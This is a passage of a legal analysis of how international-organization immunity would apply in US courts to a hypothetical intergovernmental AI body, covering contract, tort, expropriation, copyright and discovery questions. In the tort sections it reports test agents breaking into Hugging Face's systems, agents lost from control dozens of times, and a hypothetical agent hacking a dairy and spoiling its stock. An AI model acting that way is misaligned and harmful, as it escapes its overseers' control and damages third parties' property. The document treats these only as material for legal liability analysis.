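Other dealings are less clear. In *Jam*, the US government suggested that the conditional loans some development banks make to governments might not be commercial. An AI body could make a similar argument if it gave a member state free use of a model on condition that the state adopted certain safety laws, since companies don't usually bargain for legislation. The argument would be much weaker if the body charged the member the market price and only added rules on use.

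### What the suit is "based upon"

Courts have decided more of these cases on the words "based upon" than on the word "commercial". A court identifies the gravamen, the core conduct that the plaintiff complains of, and asks where it happened. This method comes from two Supreme Court cases about governments.

In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), a government hospital had recruited a man in the United States to work in Saudi Arabia. He reported safety defects there and alleged that the authorities then detained and tortured him. He also claimed that Saudi Arabia should have warned him of the risk when it recruited him. The Supreme Court held that the torture, not the recruitment, was the basis of his suit. Otherwise, almost anyone hurt abroad by a foreign government could sue in a US court by claiming that the government failed to warn them in the United States.

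*OBB Personenverkehr v. Sachs* (2015) concerned a woman who bought a European rail pass from a US travel agent and was hurt at a station in Innsbruck, Austria. She, too, complained that nobody had warned her. The court found nothing wrongful about selling the pass alone, reasoning that there would have been nothing to warn her about if the platform in Austria had been safe.

Both rulings caused trouble for the Gujarat plaintiffs, whose remaining link to the United States was that IFC staff had approved and supervised the loan in Washington. When the case returned to the trial court, Judge John Bates upheld the IFC's immunity again in February 2020, as EJIL: Talk! reports. He rejected the rule the IFC and the US government wanted, that a suit is always based upon the last act before the injury. He warned that this rule would protect organizations from many ordinary claims, including claims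 over defective design, whenever the last act happened abroad. But he held that the company's inability to build the plant without the loan was not enough to make the loan the core of the case.

The commentary argues that this makes the test circular, because the gravamen is whatever the judge thinks it is. Bates also gave weight to the "point of contact" with the plaintiff, which is hard to distinguish in practice from the last act. The criticism is fair, and such a test makes it difficult to predict the outcome of a new kind of claim, such as one over a faulty AI model.

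The D.C. Circuit affirmed in July 2021. The plaintiffs had argued that the court should consider only the IFC's own conduct, not that of the company that ran the plant. The judges replied that the exception has no such limit. They reasoned that paying out the loan would not have been wrongful if the plant had never operated or had hurt nobody. They said they were not adopting a last-act rule, and they confined the decision to this complaint.

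Judge Raymond Randolph also compared the case with *Nestlé USA v. Doe*, which the Supreme Court had decided a few weeks earlier and which concerned forced labour on cocoa farms in Ivory Coast. The plaintiffs had alleged that Nestlé made its major decisions in the United States. The Court found this too general to tie the case to the United States, because nearly every company makes decisions at its headquarters. Someone suing an AI body would face the same difficulty if the only US link were that managers in Virginia had approved a model's release.

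On 25 April 2022, the Supreme Court declined the plaintiffs' request to take the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2022). A federal court in Washington had already dismissed a similar suit against the World Bank over a dam in China, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Immunity of International Organizations Since Jam v. IFC* recounts.

Even if the gravamen had been in the United States, the IFC could have argued that another country's courts would be more suitable. US judges can dismiss a case on that ground, and they don't defer to a foreign plaintiff's choice of a US court. According to the journal's case note, *Jam* was a likely candidate for such a dismissal.

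### When a charter seems to allow lawsuits

The plaintiffs could also argue that the IFC had waived its immunity, an argument that didn't depend on where the events took place. The IFC's charter provides that "actions may be brought against the Corporation" in the courts of certain members, including any member where it has an office. The charter excludes only suits by members and people claiming through them, so it seems to permit suits by everyone else.

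Since 1983, the D.C. Circuit has read the waiver more narrowly. In *Mendaro v. World Bank*, a former employee sued the bank for sexual harassment and discrimination, relying on an identical waiver in its charter. The court held that the bank's members could only have meant to allow suits that bring the bank a corresponding benefit. The waiver therefore covers suits by borrowers and bondholders, who might refuse to deal with a bank they can't sue. It doesn't cover suits by employees, because they had an internal grievance process and their lawsuits would disrupt the bank's management of its staff.

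In the D.C. Circuit's *Osseiran v. International Finance Corporation* (2009), a Lebanese businessman negotiated to buy the IFC's 11% stake in a Beirut-based investment company. When the IFC decided to sell to a higher bidder, he sued, alleging that it had broken promises to sell him the shares and keep his offer confidential. The court let both claims proceed, reasoning that investors are more likely to buy from an organization whose promises courts can enforce.

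The Gujarat plaintiffs tried to meet the same test. They argued that the IFC requires community support for its projects, and that communities would be less willing to give it if they couldn't hold the IFC to its own conditions. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit accepted that this was a benefit "in some sense" but ruled against them. It reasoned that the claim concerned the IFC's core operations and that allowing it would expose every loan to a lawsuit in Washington. The judges also worried that using the IFC's audit as evidence against it would discourage organizations from auditing themselves.

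Pillard thought this doctrine was wrong as well. Companies that do regular business with an international organization can protect themselves by contract. One software developer had a clause allowing it to sue the European Space Agency in New Jersey. A fisherman beside a power plant has no chance to negotiate, yet under *Mendaro* the charter's waiver helps only the company. Breyer defended the test as a way to keep out suits that would interfere with an organization's public work.

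Pillard's criticism is persuasive, since the members wrote a broad waiver when they could have written a narrower one. But *Mendaro* is still the law in the D.C. Circuit. That court said in 2021 that it was still bound by its earlier ruling on the IFC's waiver, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear a petition that also raised the waiver issue.

An AI charter with the same sentence would probably allow suits by customers, suppliers and lenders, but not by a novelist whose books were in the training data or a bystander harmed by a model.

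### The Cuban doctors' case

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) has so far fared worse in court than the IFC. Under the Mais Médicos ("More Doctors") programme, Brazil hired thousands of Cuban health workers for poor communities. Brazilian officials wanted to avoid a direct agreement with Cuba, which would have needed approval from Brazil's Congress, so they brought in PAHO as an intermediary.

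Four of the doctors sued PAHO in 2018, alleging that Cuba had forced them to take part. According to their complaint, Brazil paid PAHO through a Citibank account in Washington, and PAHO sent 85% of the money to Cuba, sent 10% to the doctors, and kept 5%.

The trial judge held that PAHO was immune from the claims that it had itself forced people to work or trafficked them, which concerned conduct abroad. But the judge let a claim continue under a US statute that forbids anyone to benefit knowingly from a venture that uses forced labour. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in *Rodriguez v. Pan American Health Organization* (2022).

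The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) relied on *Jam*, arguing that moving money for a fee is an ordinary service and that only the forced labour abroad could make it wrongful. The court answered that the statute makes profiting from forced labour illegal in itself, and that PAHO had allegedly received, forwarded and kept the money in Washington. In *Jam*, by contrast, the loan was lawful and the damage came from a power plant. The court also held that judges should identify the gravamen, or core, of each claim separately, so one part of a lawsuit can survive when the rest fails.

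PAHO's argument was better than that answer suggests. Taking a 5% fee is illegal only if somebody is forcing people to work, and here the forced labor happened abroad. The cases are easiest to reconcile by asking what the law forbids. If Congress has prohibited the US conduct in its own right, a suit can be based upon that conduct, even if the prohibition depends on events in another country. In *Human Trafficking and the "Commercial Activity" exceptions to International Immunities*, Okeke (2022) saw the decision as expanding the exception.

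PAHO also claimed immunity under the constitution of its parent body, the World Health Organization, which provides for "such privileges and immunities as may be necessary" for its work. The D.C. Circuit held that this clause is not self-executing because it is too general for a judge to apply and the next article leaves the details to a separate agreement. The United States never ratified that agreement, the specialized agencies' convention. The court rejected PAHO's argument that the country had implicitly accepted the convention's terms by joining the WHO.

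On Transnational Litigation Blog, lawyers whose firm represents the WHO object that its constitution needs no further law to take effect in US courts, because Congress approved US membership by ordinary legislation. The 2022 opinion doesn't address that argument. Even if they are right, a judge would still find it hard to define which immunities are "necessary".

The 2022 ruling for the doctors established only that their allegations, if true, would defeat PAHO's immunity. PAHO then filed a second motion with evidence, including bank statements. It said that none of the programme's money had entered the United States, and that the 5% was closer to a sovereign activity than a commercial one. The doctors asked for documents to test these claims. After nearly two years of failed negotiation, the judge ordered PAHO to answer ten document requests and two written questions and to provide one witness.

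PAHO immediately appealed the disclosure order, which most defendants can't do in the middle of a case. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal on 14 August 2026 in *Rodriguez v. Pan American Health Organization*. It held that a defendant cannot immediately appeal a disclosure order if a court has already found that the complaint adequately alleges an exception to immunity, the defendant has disputed those allegations, and the order concerns the theory that the court accepted. An immediate appeal is still possible if a judge orders disclosure without first checking the complaint. A higher court can also intervene if an order is especially bad.

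The ruling should shorten these cases somewhat, and it applies equally to foreign governments. Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Holds Jurisdictional Discovery in FSIA Cases Not Immediately Appealable* (2026), whose author joined a brief urging this result, calls the ruling "a triumph of common sense". But an organization can still seek dismissal on immunity grounds twice and appeal immediately each time it loses. The doctors' case was almost eight years old in August 2026, and no court had made a final decision on whether PAHO was immune.

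An AI body could face similar requests for information. To decide whether a service operated in the United States, a judge might ask which data centre processed a customer's queries and which staff in Virginia managed the account. The organization might object that its archives are inviolable, a protection separate from immunity from suit.

### Two customers, with only the IOIA

Suppose the President has designated the example organization, and neither its charter nor any other treaty changes its immunity in a US court.

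A hospital group in Ohio has a five-year contract for access to the organization's model, which runs in the Virginia data centre. In the second year the organization cuts the group off, and the group sues for the $40 million it will cost to replace the service.

Immunity should not bar the suit. Selling access is a commercial activity, and the organization does it in the United States. The claim is based upon the organization's failure to provide a service from Virginia to Ohio, so the core of the case is also in the United States. The hospital group doesn't need a statute like the one in the Cuban doctors' case, because breaking the contract is itself the wrong.

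The organization's best reply is that its council voted in Geneva to withdraw the model for safety reasons, and that no US judge should review a decision by 12 governments. The IFC gave a similar warning in Jam. The reply would probably fail, because a private company can also stop serving a customer for safety reasons, and an act's purpose doesn't determine whether it is commercial. The reply would be stronger if the council had used a regulatory power that no company has, such as an order binding every AI developer in the member states. Even then, the hospital group could argue that its claim concerned the contract, not the order.

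So the hospital group would probably get a hearing, but perhaps not soon. It would still have to prove that the organization broke the contract, and an arbitration clause could keep the dispute out of court. If it won, a separate immunity from execution could still prevent it from collecting the $40 million.

The second customer, a water company in Kenya, buys access from the organization's sales staff in Virginia and uses the model to control its pumps. The model gives a bad instruction, several pumps burst, and the flood wrecks a treatment plant. The company sues in the United States for negligence.

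This claim would probably fail because the sale in Virginia was harmless in itself, like the sale of the rail pass in *Sachs*, and the damage happened in Kenya. Adding a claim that the organization should have warned its customers wouldn't change the outcome.

The water company has an argument that the Gujarat plaintiffs lacked, because the computer that produced the bad instruction was in Virginia, while the platform in *Sachs* was in Austria and the power plant was in India. If engineers in Virginia had also trained the model carelessly, the company could describe the case as one of defective design in the United States, which is the kind of claim Judge Bates did not want to exclude automatically. The organization would answer that a bad instruction on a server hurts nobody until a pump acts on it. The organization has the stronger argument under existing cases, but none of them involved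 a product that was still operating in the United States when it did its damage abroad. The company's case would be weaker if the model had run in the French data centre, and weaker still if it had run on the company's own machines.

The water company could also sue over the money it paid. If it had bought a year of access and received six months, a suit for a refund would concern a broken promise to provide service from Virginia. Because judges in Washington consider each claim separately, the refund claim might go ahead even if they dismissed the flood claim. The company couldn't recover the cost of the treatment plant just by calling the flood a breach of contract, since the Supreme Court rejected that sort of relabelling in *Sachs*.

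The choice of court could affect the result. *Mendaro* and *Rodriguez* bind federal trial courts in Washington, D.C., but not those in Virginia, which have to follow only the Supreme Court and their own appeals court.

### The same customers with a full-immunity charter

If the charter gives the organization immunity from "every form of legal process", as the UN's convention does, and that clause applies in US courts, either directly or through an act of Congress, both lawsuits fail unless the organization agrees to them. The judge does not have to decide whether selling access is commercial or where the pumps burst.

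Other wording would lead elsewhere, and the differences are easy to miss in a draft treaty.

| What the charter provides | Ohio hospital group | Kenyan water company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on immunity | Suit probably proceeds | Flood claim probably fails |
| "Necessary" immunities, with details to follow | Suit probably proceeds, because the clause has no direct effect | Flood claim probably fails |
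| Immunity from every form of legal process, with effect in US law | Suit fails without a waiver | Suit fails without a waiver |
| "Actions may be brought", as in the IFC's charter | Suit proceeds | The waiver might save the flood claim |

The last row is surprising. In *Osseiran* the buyer was Lebanese and the shares were in a company based in Beirut, but the D.C. Circuit didn't ask where the wrong had occurred, because the waiver was enough. The Kenyan company is also a customer, the sort of plaintiff more likely to benefit from a waiver under *Mendaro*. The organization would reply that the safety of its model is a core operation, like the IFC's lending, and that argument might succeed.

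The hospital group could have a way to settle its dispute even if the organization had full immunity. When the United States gave the Organization of American States full immunity in its headquarters agreement, the organization promised in return to provide another way of settling disputes that a plaintiff could have brought to court against a foreign government. A 1992 State Department letter, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Jam*, records this promise. A promise in the same terms would cover a dispute over a contract like the hospital group's, but probably not one over the flood in Kenya.

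## Suits over harm done by a model, and suits by former owners

The Ohio hospital group and the Kenyan water company chose to do business with the example organization, but it could also harm people who never did. Suppose it is testing an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. The agent gets onto the internet, breaks into the computers of a dairy in Ohio and switches off the refrigeration, spoiling $3 million of milk and cheese.

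In a similar incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If an international organization had run that test, a victim suing in the United States would have needed an exception to its immunity. The most likely one is the FSIA's exception for noncommercial torts. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or trespass, that a victim can sue over without a contract.

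The exception helps only if the organization's immunity comes from the IOIA, not from a full-immunity charter.

### What the tort exception covers

The exception in the U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* allows suits for "money damages" against a foreign state over personal injury, death, or damage to or loss of property. The harm must occur in the United States and result from a wrongful act or omission by the state or by an employee doing the state's work. After *Jam*, a court would very probably apply the exception to international organizations too.

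An AI agent is neither an official nor an employee, so the dairy would have to blame the organization itself or the staff who launched the agent and failed to watch it. Spoiled milk is clearly damaged property, but stolen data is harder to classify. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and a judge might doubt that reading a file damages it.

The tort exception covers only money damages, so it can't support an order to delete or change a model. It also excludes claims for libel, slander, misrepresentation, deceit and interference with contract rights. If a model's output to patients falsely stated that an Ohio surgeon had lost her licence, her libel claim would fall outside the exception, even though false statements are an obvious way for a chatbot to hurt someone. These limits don't apply to the commercial activity exception, so a victim who could base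 the claim on a paid service in the United States would do better to try that exception first.

### Spyware sent from abroad

The case most relevant to AI agents is that of an Ethiopian-born American in Maryland who sued under the name Kidane. In late 2012 or early 2013 he opened an email attachment that allegedly installed FinSpy, a surveillance program sold only to governments. It recorded what he and his family did on the computer and communicated with a server in Ethiopia. According to EFF, the digital rights group that represented him, the spying ended days after researchers published a report identifying the server's internet address.

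Kidane sued Ethiopia under the federal Wiretap Act and Maryland privacy law. In *Doe v. The Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that U.S. courts had no jurisdiction over either claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the noncommercial tort exception to foreign sovereign immunity applies only if the "entire tort" occurs in the United States, including the act that sets off the injury. Kidane completed the infection of his computer by opening an email attachment in Maryland, but the spyware was programmed abroad and sent from there, and the intent to spy was also formed abroad.

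She relied on *Jerez v. Cuba*, in which a former prisoner alleged that someone had injected him with hepatitis C in a Cuban jail. He argued that a new tort occurred each time the virus copied itself in his body after he reached the United States. The court treated this as continuing harm from an act in Cuba. A plaintiff could make the same argument about an agent that copied itself from a French server onto US machines, but it would probably fail for the same reason.

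The *Jerez* opinion had also suggested that a bomb or an anthrax package delivered from abroad would be different, because it would do all its damage in the United States. Kidane compared the spyware to the package. Henderson replied that the remark was not part of the court's ruling and did not bind later judges.

Kidane had a good argument from the wording, because the phrase "occurring in the United States" follows the injury and the loss, and nothing in the sentence expressly requires the wrongful act to happen there too. He also pointed to a European convention that required the person who caused the harm to be present in the country, a condition Congress left out of the FSIA. Henderson thought he was reading too much into that omission. The State Department's legal adviser had told Congress that the two texts were generally consistent.

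Kidane's reading fits the sentence better, but the entire-tort rule is well established. The D.C. Circuit has applied it since 1984, and the Sixth Circuit adopted it in *O'Bryan v. Holy See* in 2009.

### An agent in Geneva and an agent in Virginia

No court has applied the rule to an AI agent, so what follows is inference from *Doe*.

If staff in Geneva built the agent and launched it from French servers, the dairy would probably lose. Kidane lost even though he was injured in Maryland and FinSpy ran on his own computer, so it wouldn't help the dairy that the damage happened in Ohio or that the agent ran commands on its computers. EFF has objected that Americans ought to be safe from remote-controlled, malware and robot attacks, but under *Doe* the victim of such an attack can't use the tort exception.

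If staff in Virginia built the agent and launched it from the Virginia data centre, the whole tort happened in the United States. The dairy could sue unless one of the exclusions applied.

A real organization would probably mix the two. Suppose its council in Geneva approves the test and engineers in Virginia run it. *Doe* distinguished a case in which two gunmen killed a man in California, allegedly on the orders of a Taiwanese admiral. The killing was a tort in itself, whatever had happened in Taiwan. By analogy, careless supervision in Virginia is negligence wherever the instructions came from. The dairy should base its case on that supervision and leave out any complaint about how colleagues in France designed the model.

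The reverse case, in which an engineer in Geneva launches the agent on servers in Virginia, is harder. The court in *Doe* gave most weight to what people did and intended, so the organization has a strong argument when those people are abroad. The dairy could answer that negligence, unlike spying, requires no intent, and that leaving a dangerous program running in Virginia is an omission in Virginia. The organization also owns the attacking machine, whereas Ethiopia used Kidane's own computer against him. A judge could rule for either side.

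The rule creates a bad incentive, because an organization with data centres in both countries can reduce its exposure to suits from American victims by running its riskiest tests in France.

### Choices based on policy

Even a tort committed entirely in Virginia may fall outside the exception, which excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", whether or not the defendant abused its discretion. Courts first check whether any rule left the defendant no choice. If none did, they ask whether the choice involved social, economic or political policy. *Usoyan v. Republic of Turkey* (Henderson, 2021) dealt with attacks on protesters. No federal rule had prescribed what Turkey should do, but the attacks did not rest on policy, so the exclusion did not protect Turkey.

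An AI body's council makes policy when it decides how much to spend on monitoring or how much risk to accept in a test, but a technician who forgets to close a network connection is not making policy. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack includes allegations of both types. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, and that it broke its own internal policies.

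An international organization would defend the first as a policy choice, and might well succeed. The second gives a victim a better case, because staff who ignore a binding rule aren't exercising discretion. But *Usoyan* refers to federal statutes, regulations and policies, so it is an open question whether an organization's own safety manual counts.

The trial judge in Kidane's case held that the exclusion cannot protect illegal conduct (Letters Blogatory, *Case of the Day*, 2016). The D.C. Circuit did not decide that question. The trial judge's rule would help a victim of deliberate hacking by a government. It would help the dairy less, because hacking is generally a crime only if somebody intends it, and perhaps nobody told the agent to break in.

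Keitner (2025) argues in *Statutory Copy-Pasting and Sovereign Immunity* that Congress should abolish the exclusion. Congress copied the wording from a statute on the US government's own liability, where the exclusion is partly meant to stop American judges from second-guessing other branches of their government. The criticism is persuasive because a foreign government is not one of those branches. An international organization could still defend the exclusion with the IFC's argument from *Jam* that one member's courts should not second-guess the other members. In a petition against the Holy See, Herman Law (2026) asked the Supreme Court to rule on the exclusion's scope.

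### When a government takes a developer's assets

A developer might sue to recover a model that a government had seized and given to the organization. The FSIA has an exception to immunity for property "taken in violation of international law". According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Narrows the FSIA’s Expropriation Exception (Again)*, the claimant must also show one of two links to the United States. Either the property, or something exchanged for it, is in the country in connection with the defendant's commercial activity there, or an agency of the foreign state owns or operates it and does business in the United States.

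A company that willingly sold or licensed its weights has suffered no taking, so the example organization's supplier cannot claim one unless a government forced the deal.

*Federal Republic of Germany v. Philipp*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2021, concerned a collection of medieval relics held by three art firms whose owners were Jewish residents of Frankfurt. According to the owners' heirs, Hermann Goering used political persecution and physical threats to force the firms to sell the collection to Prussia in 1935 for about a third of its value. The heirs sued in Washington for $250 million, arguing that the sale was an act of genocide and so violated international law.

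The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Germany. Chief Justice Roberts explained that the exception refers to the international law of expropriation, which developed to protect foreigners and treats a state's taking of its own nationals' property as a domestic matter. He quoted the U.S. Secretary of State's 1938 letter to Mexico, which accepted Mexico's right to nationalize its own citizens' oil property but not Americans'. The Court also feared that the heirs' reading would let plaintiffs present any human rights claim as a property claim and avoid the limits on the FSIA's other exceptions.

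In April 2026 a U.S. statute removed this obstacle for people who lost property to Nazi persecution between 1933 and 1945, but not for AI developers. Congress named *Philipp* in the text, which became law on 13 April according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Revised HEAR Act* (2026).

So if the US government ordered a US developer to hand its weights to the example organization, the developer could not use this exception. It would have a better claim against the US government, for compensation under the Fifth Amendment. If France seized the same company's servers in Marseille without payment and gave them to the organization, the exception could apply. But many companies operate through local subsidiaries. If a French subsidiary owned the servers, France would have taken them from a French national, and the US parent would have to show that it had lost rights of its own.

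### Tracing the weights

The claimant also has to trace the property. In *Republic of Hungary v. Simon* (2025), Holocaust survivors and heirs alleged that Hungary had sold their families' belongings and mixed the proceeds with other government money. Hungary later spent money from the same funds on business in the United States. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this was not a sufficient link between the property and the United States. According to White & Case's *US Supreme Court Rejects Application of Commingling Theory in Holocaust Expropriation Case*, plaintiffs must trace to the United States either the property itself or whatever the taker exchanged for it.

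Model weights are probably easier to trace than money. If the organization runs an exact copy in Virginia, the developer can compare the two files, and the organization's sale of access to US customers supplies the commercial link. Chips can be traced by their serial numbers. But if the organization sells seized chips and pays the proceeds into its general budget, the developer is in much the same position as the plaintiffs in *Simon*.

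If the organization trained the model for a few more weeks, it could hardly claim that the weights were a new object. But if it trained a smaller model to imitate the first one's answers (distillation) and then deleted the original, the new file would contain none of the original weights, and nobody would have exchanged one model for the other. Under *Simon* the developer would probably lose, even though the organization kept much of what made the model valuable.

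### A defendant with no nationals

Congress wrote the expropriation exception for states, and parts of it fit an international organization awkwardly. The wording doesn't specify that the defendant must have taken the property, so an organization that received seized assets could probably be sued under it. One link the exception accepts, the defendant's own commercial activity, is easy to apply to an organization. The other requires an "agency or instrumentality", which might describe a company the organization owns but hardly the organization itself.

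The case would be harder if the charter let the organization's council order developers to surrender dangerous models. An organization has no nationals, so *Philipp* does not settle whether such a taking is domestic, and no court has decided the question. A US developer would argue that an order from 12 governments is an international matter. The organization would reply that the United States agreed to the procedure and that US officials carried it out against a US company. The organization's argument is stronger if US officials seize the weights under US law and then pass them on, and weaker if the order binds the developer directly.

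Congress could also give former owners a separate right to sue. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 lets people sue anyone who "traffics" in property that Cuba confiscated. In *Exxon Mobil v. Corporación CIMEX* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the Act itself removes the immunity of Cuban state companies, so Exxon needs no FSIA exception. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Says Helms-Burton Abrogates Foreign Sovereign Immunity* lists the Court's reasons, beginning with the Act's definition of "person", which includes a foreign state's agencies. A similar law on seized AI assets that defined "person" to include international organizations would probably remove their IOIA immunity from such claims. They would keep their immunity from execution, as the Cuban companies did.

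### A copyright suit when the weights move

Suppose a novelist brought the training-data suit against the example organization's supplier in federal court, and the company transfers the weights halfway through.

Her claim for damages against the company survives the transfer because it concerns copying the company has already done. The judge can still order the company to delete any copy of the model it kept.

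Under Rule 25(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a defendant transfers disputed property during a lawsuit, the case continues against that defendant unless the judge, on request, substitutes the new owner or adds it as a second defendant. The new owner is ordinarily bound by the result. The novelist could therefore ask the judge to add the organization and order it to delete its copy.

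The organization would claim immunity. The plaintiff could cite Supreme Court decisions that judge a court's jurisdiction by the facts on the day the suit began. In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the Court looked at who owned a company on that day to decide whether it counted as part of a foreign state. The organization would probably still win the argument, because those decisions concern a court's power over parties already in the case. The organization would be a new party with its own immunity, and the federal procedural rules can't enlarge a court's jurisdiction.

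With only IOIA immunity, however, the organization might still have to defend the case. It copies the weights onto machines in Virginia and sells access to them, so the novelist could sue over those copies under the commercial activity exception. She would have to show that the weights themselves infringe her copyright, which the organization would dispute. It would probably also argue that forced deletion would confiscate its property, which the IOIA separately forbids. If its charter gave it full immunity, a court would not hear any of these arguments.

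A plaintiff's best chance is to act before the transfer, while the court has full power over the company. In *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held that federal courts may not freeze a defendant's assets merely to secure a future award of money. A judge could more easily order the company to keep the weights until the case ends if the plaintiff wants them deleted. A plaintiff who fears a transfer therefore has reason to ask for deletion from the start.

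### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued two OpenAI entities in a state court in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. It alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which is interference with a right shared by a whole community. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

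The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, and any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance.

Nobody has proposed that OpenAI move the models to the example organization before trial, and the consequences described here are inferred. California procedure, like Rule 25(c), lets a case continue against the original party after a transfer. The claims for money would go ahead because they concern what OpenAI did while it had the models. If the organization paid for the models, California might argue that some of the price was profit from the violations.

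The orders would lose much of their force, because a judge could still forbid OpenAI to test other models unsafely but couldn't make it fix a testing environment that another body now runs. California has named 100 unidentified defendants, a common way to leave room to add parties later, but adding the organization would not remove its immunity. The tort exception would not help either, because the state is not asking for money damages for an injury. California would have to rely on the commercial activity exception and argue that testing models in Virginia is part of an AI business.

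A transfer would do more harm to another November 2026 case, in which four civil society groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California business law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, as its title suggests. If the models and the testing moved to an immune body, the groups might win, but the companies would have little left to change.

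Florida's case would better withstand a transfer. The state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 for negligence, strict liability and other claims, seeking damages and penalties as well as court orders, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A transfer would not protect Altman, even if he later joined the organization's staff, because officials' immunity would not cover what he did in his earlier job.

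No court has ruled on any of these transfers, so the entries below are inferences too.

| What the plaintiff wants | From the original company | From the organization, IOIA only | From the organization, full immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the company's past conduct | Still available | Probably not, unless it agreed to take on the liability | No, without a waiver |
| Deletion of the transferred copy | Only if the company can still recall it | Possible, if the claim is based upon commercial use in the United States | No, without a waiver |
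| Safer testing in future | Only for tests it still runs | Possible on the same condition | No, without a waiver |

### Transfers meant to defeat creditors

Money claims survive a transfer, but they are worth little if the company has nothing left. In most US states, a creditor can challenge a transfer that the debtor made to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. It can also challenge one in which the debtor received too little in return and was insolvent, or became so as a result. These state laws are usually based on a model statute, the Uniform Voidable Transactions Act. A person with a disputed claim still before a court counts as a creditor, so the novelist would qualify.

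Courts infer a debtor's intent from the circumstances. They are more likely to suspect a transfer if the debtor has just been sued, gives away nearly everything it owns, hides the transfer or keeps control of the asset afterwards. A court would probably be suspicious of a developer that donated its only model to the example organization a week before trial and kept using it for free. But a company with billions in revenue that sold one model at a fair price would face little risk, because its creditors could still collect.

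If the creditor wins, the court can cancel the transfer or make the recipient pay the asset's value. Either remedy requires a claim against the recipient, so the organization could raise immunity as a defense. If it has only IOIA immunity, the creditor could argue that a purchase is commercial activity, provided the core of the deal took place in the United States. Full immunity would end the claim against the organization, and the creditor could then recover only from the company, including from whatever the company was paid for the asset.

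A donation might expose the organization to a different exception in the FSIA, which allows suits over rights in property in the United States that a state acquired "by succession or gift". Congress presumably had inheritances in mind, and a judge might limit the exception to them. But the literal text covers a donated model on a server in Virginia, and a creditor trying to cancel the gift could argue that the suit concerns rights in that property.

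## Subpoenas, searches and criminal investigations

If a US court agrees to hear a claim against the example organization, the plaintiff still has to prove it. The novelist needs to show that her books were in the training data, and the dairy needs to show that an engineer left the agent unwatched. Most of that evidence is in the organization's own files. Plaintiffs in US lawsuits usually get such files through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. To get evidence from someone outside the case, they can use a subpoena, an order to produce documents or testify. Prosecutors can use both subpoenas and search warrants.

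An organization that has lost its immunity from suit may still be able to refuse most of these demands.

### Two standards in the IOIA

Section 2 of the IOIA, found in the U.S. Code's *Privileges, exemptions, and immunities of international organizations*, uses two standards. Section 2(b), the provision at issue in *Jam*, ties an organization's immunity from lawsuits and "every form of judicial process" to that of foreign governments. Section 2(c), which *Jam* did not change, protects property and archives without reference to foreign governments. An organization's property is "immune from search, unless such immunity be expressly waived, and from confiscation", and its archives are "inviolable".

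A subpoena could fall under either standard. It is a form of judicial process, which points to section 2(b). Foreign governments that lose their immunity generally have to take part in discovery like other defendants, and in *Republic of Argentina v. NML Capital* (2014) the Supreme Court refused to read into the FSIA a protection from discovery that Congress hadn't written. On that view, the novelist gets her documents. But if the documents are archives, which Congress made inviolable, an order to produce them may interfere with that protection.

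She could argue that section 2(b) deals with court orders and section 2(c) with physical intrusion, and that a right to sue means little if the defendant can withhold the evidence. The organization would respond that the archives clause has no exceptions. It could also cite foreign embassies' archives, which a separate treaty keeps inviolable even when someone can sue the government that runs the embassy. The organization has a somewhat stronger argument on the text, but US courts haven't settled the question. A trial judge has ordered PAHO to answer document requests in the Cuban doctors' case.

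### The World Bank's files on a bridge

The most detailed ruling on similar words comes from Canada. The World Bank was to be one of the main lenders for a $2.9 billion bridge in Bangladesh, and the Canadian engineering company SNC-Lavalin bid for the contract to supervise construction. Tipsters emailed the Bank's anti-corruption unit alleging that people at SNC-Lavalin were involved in bribery. The unit passed the emails, its own reports and other documents to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which used them to get permission for wiretaps. Prosecutors charged three former SNC-Lavalin employees and a representative of a Bangladeshi official.

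To challenge the wiretaps in court, the accused needed to find out what the police knew when they applied for them. According to the official summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgments on Applications for Leave*, the sergeant who wrote the application took no handwritten notes and lost all his emails from the investigation because of a computer problem, though copies of many existed elsewhere. The accused therefore asked for the Bank's files and for testimony from two of its investigators.

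The World Bank didn't appear at the hearing, so the prosecutor had to argue for its immunity, according to Gowling WLG's *World Bank immunity upheld by Supreme Court of Canada* (2016). The trial judge ordered the Bank to produce the documents. He thought it had given up its immunity by helping the police, and he doubted that the files were "archives". He also read "inviolable" as protecting documents from search and seizure, but not from an order to produce them for inspection.

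In *World Bank Group v. Wallace* (2016), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada read "archives" to mean the Bank's entire collection of stored documents, and "inviolable" to rule out any forced disclosure, including a production order. They also held that the Bank did not have to show that it needed immunity in this particular case, because its member states had agreed on specific immunities in advance and had not included that condition.

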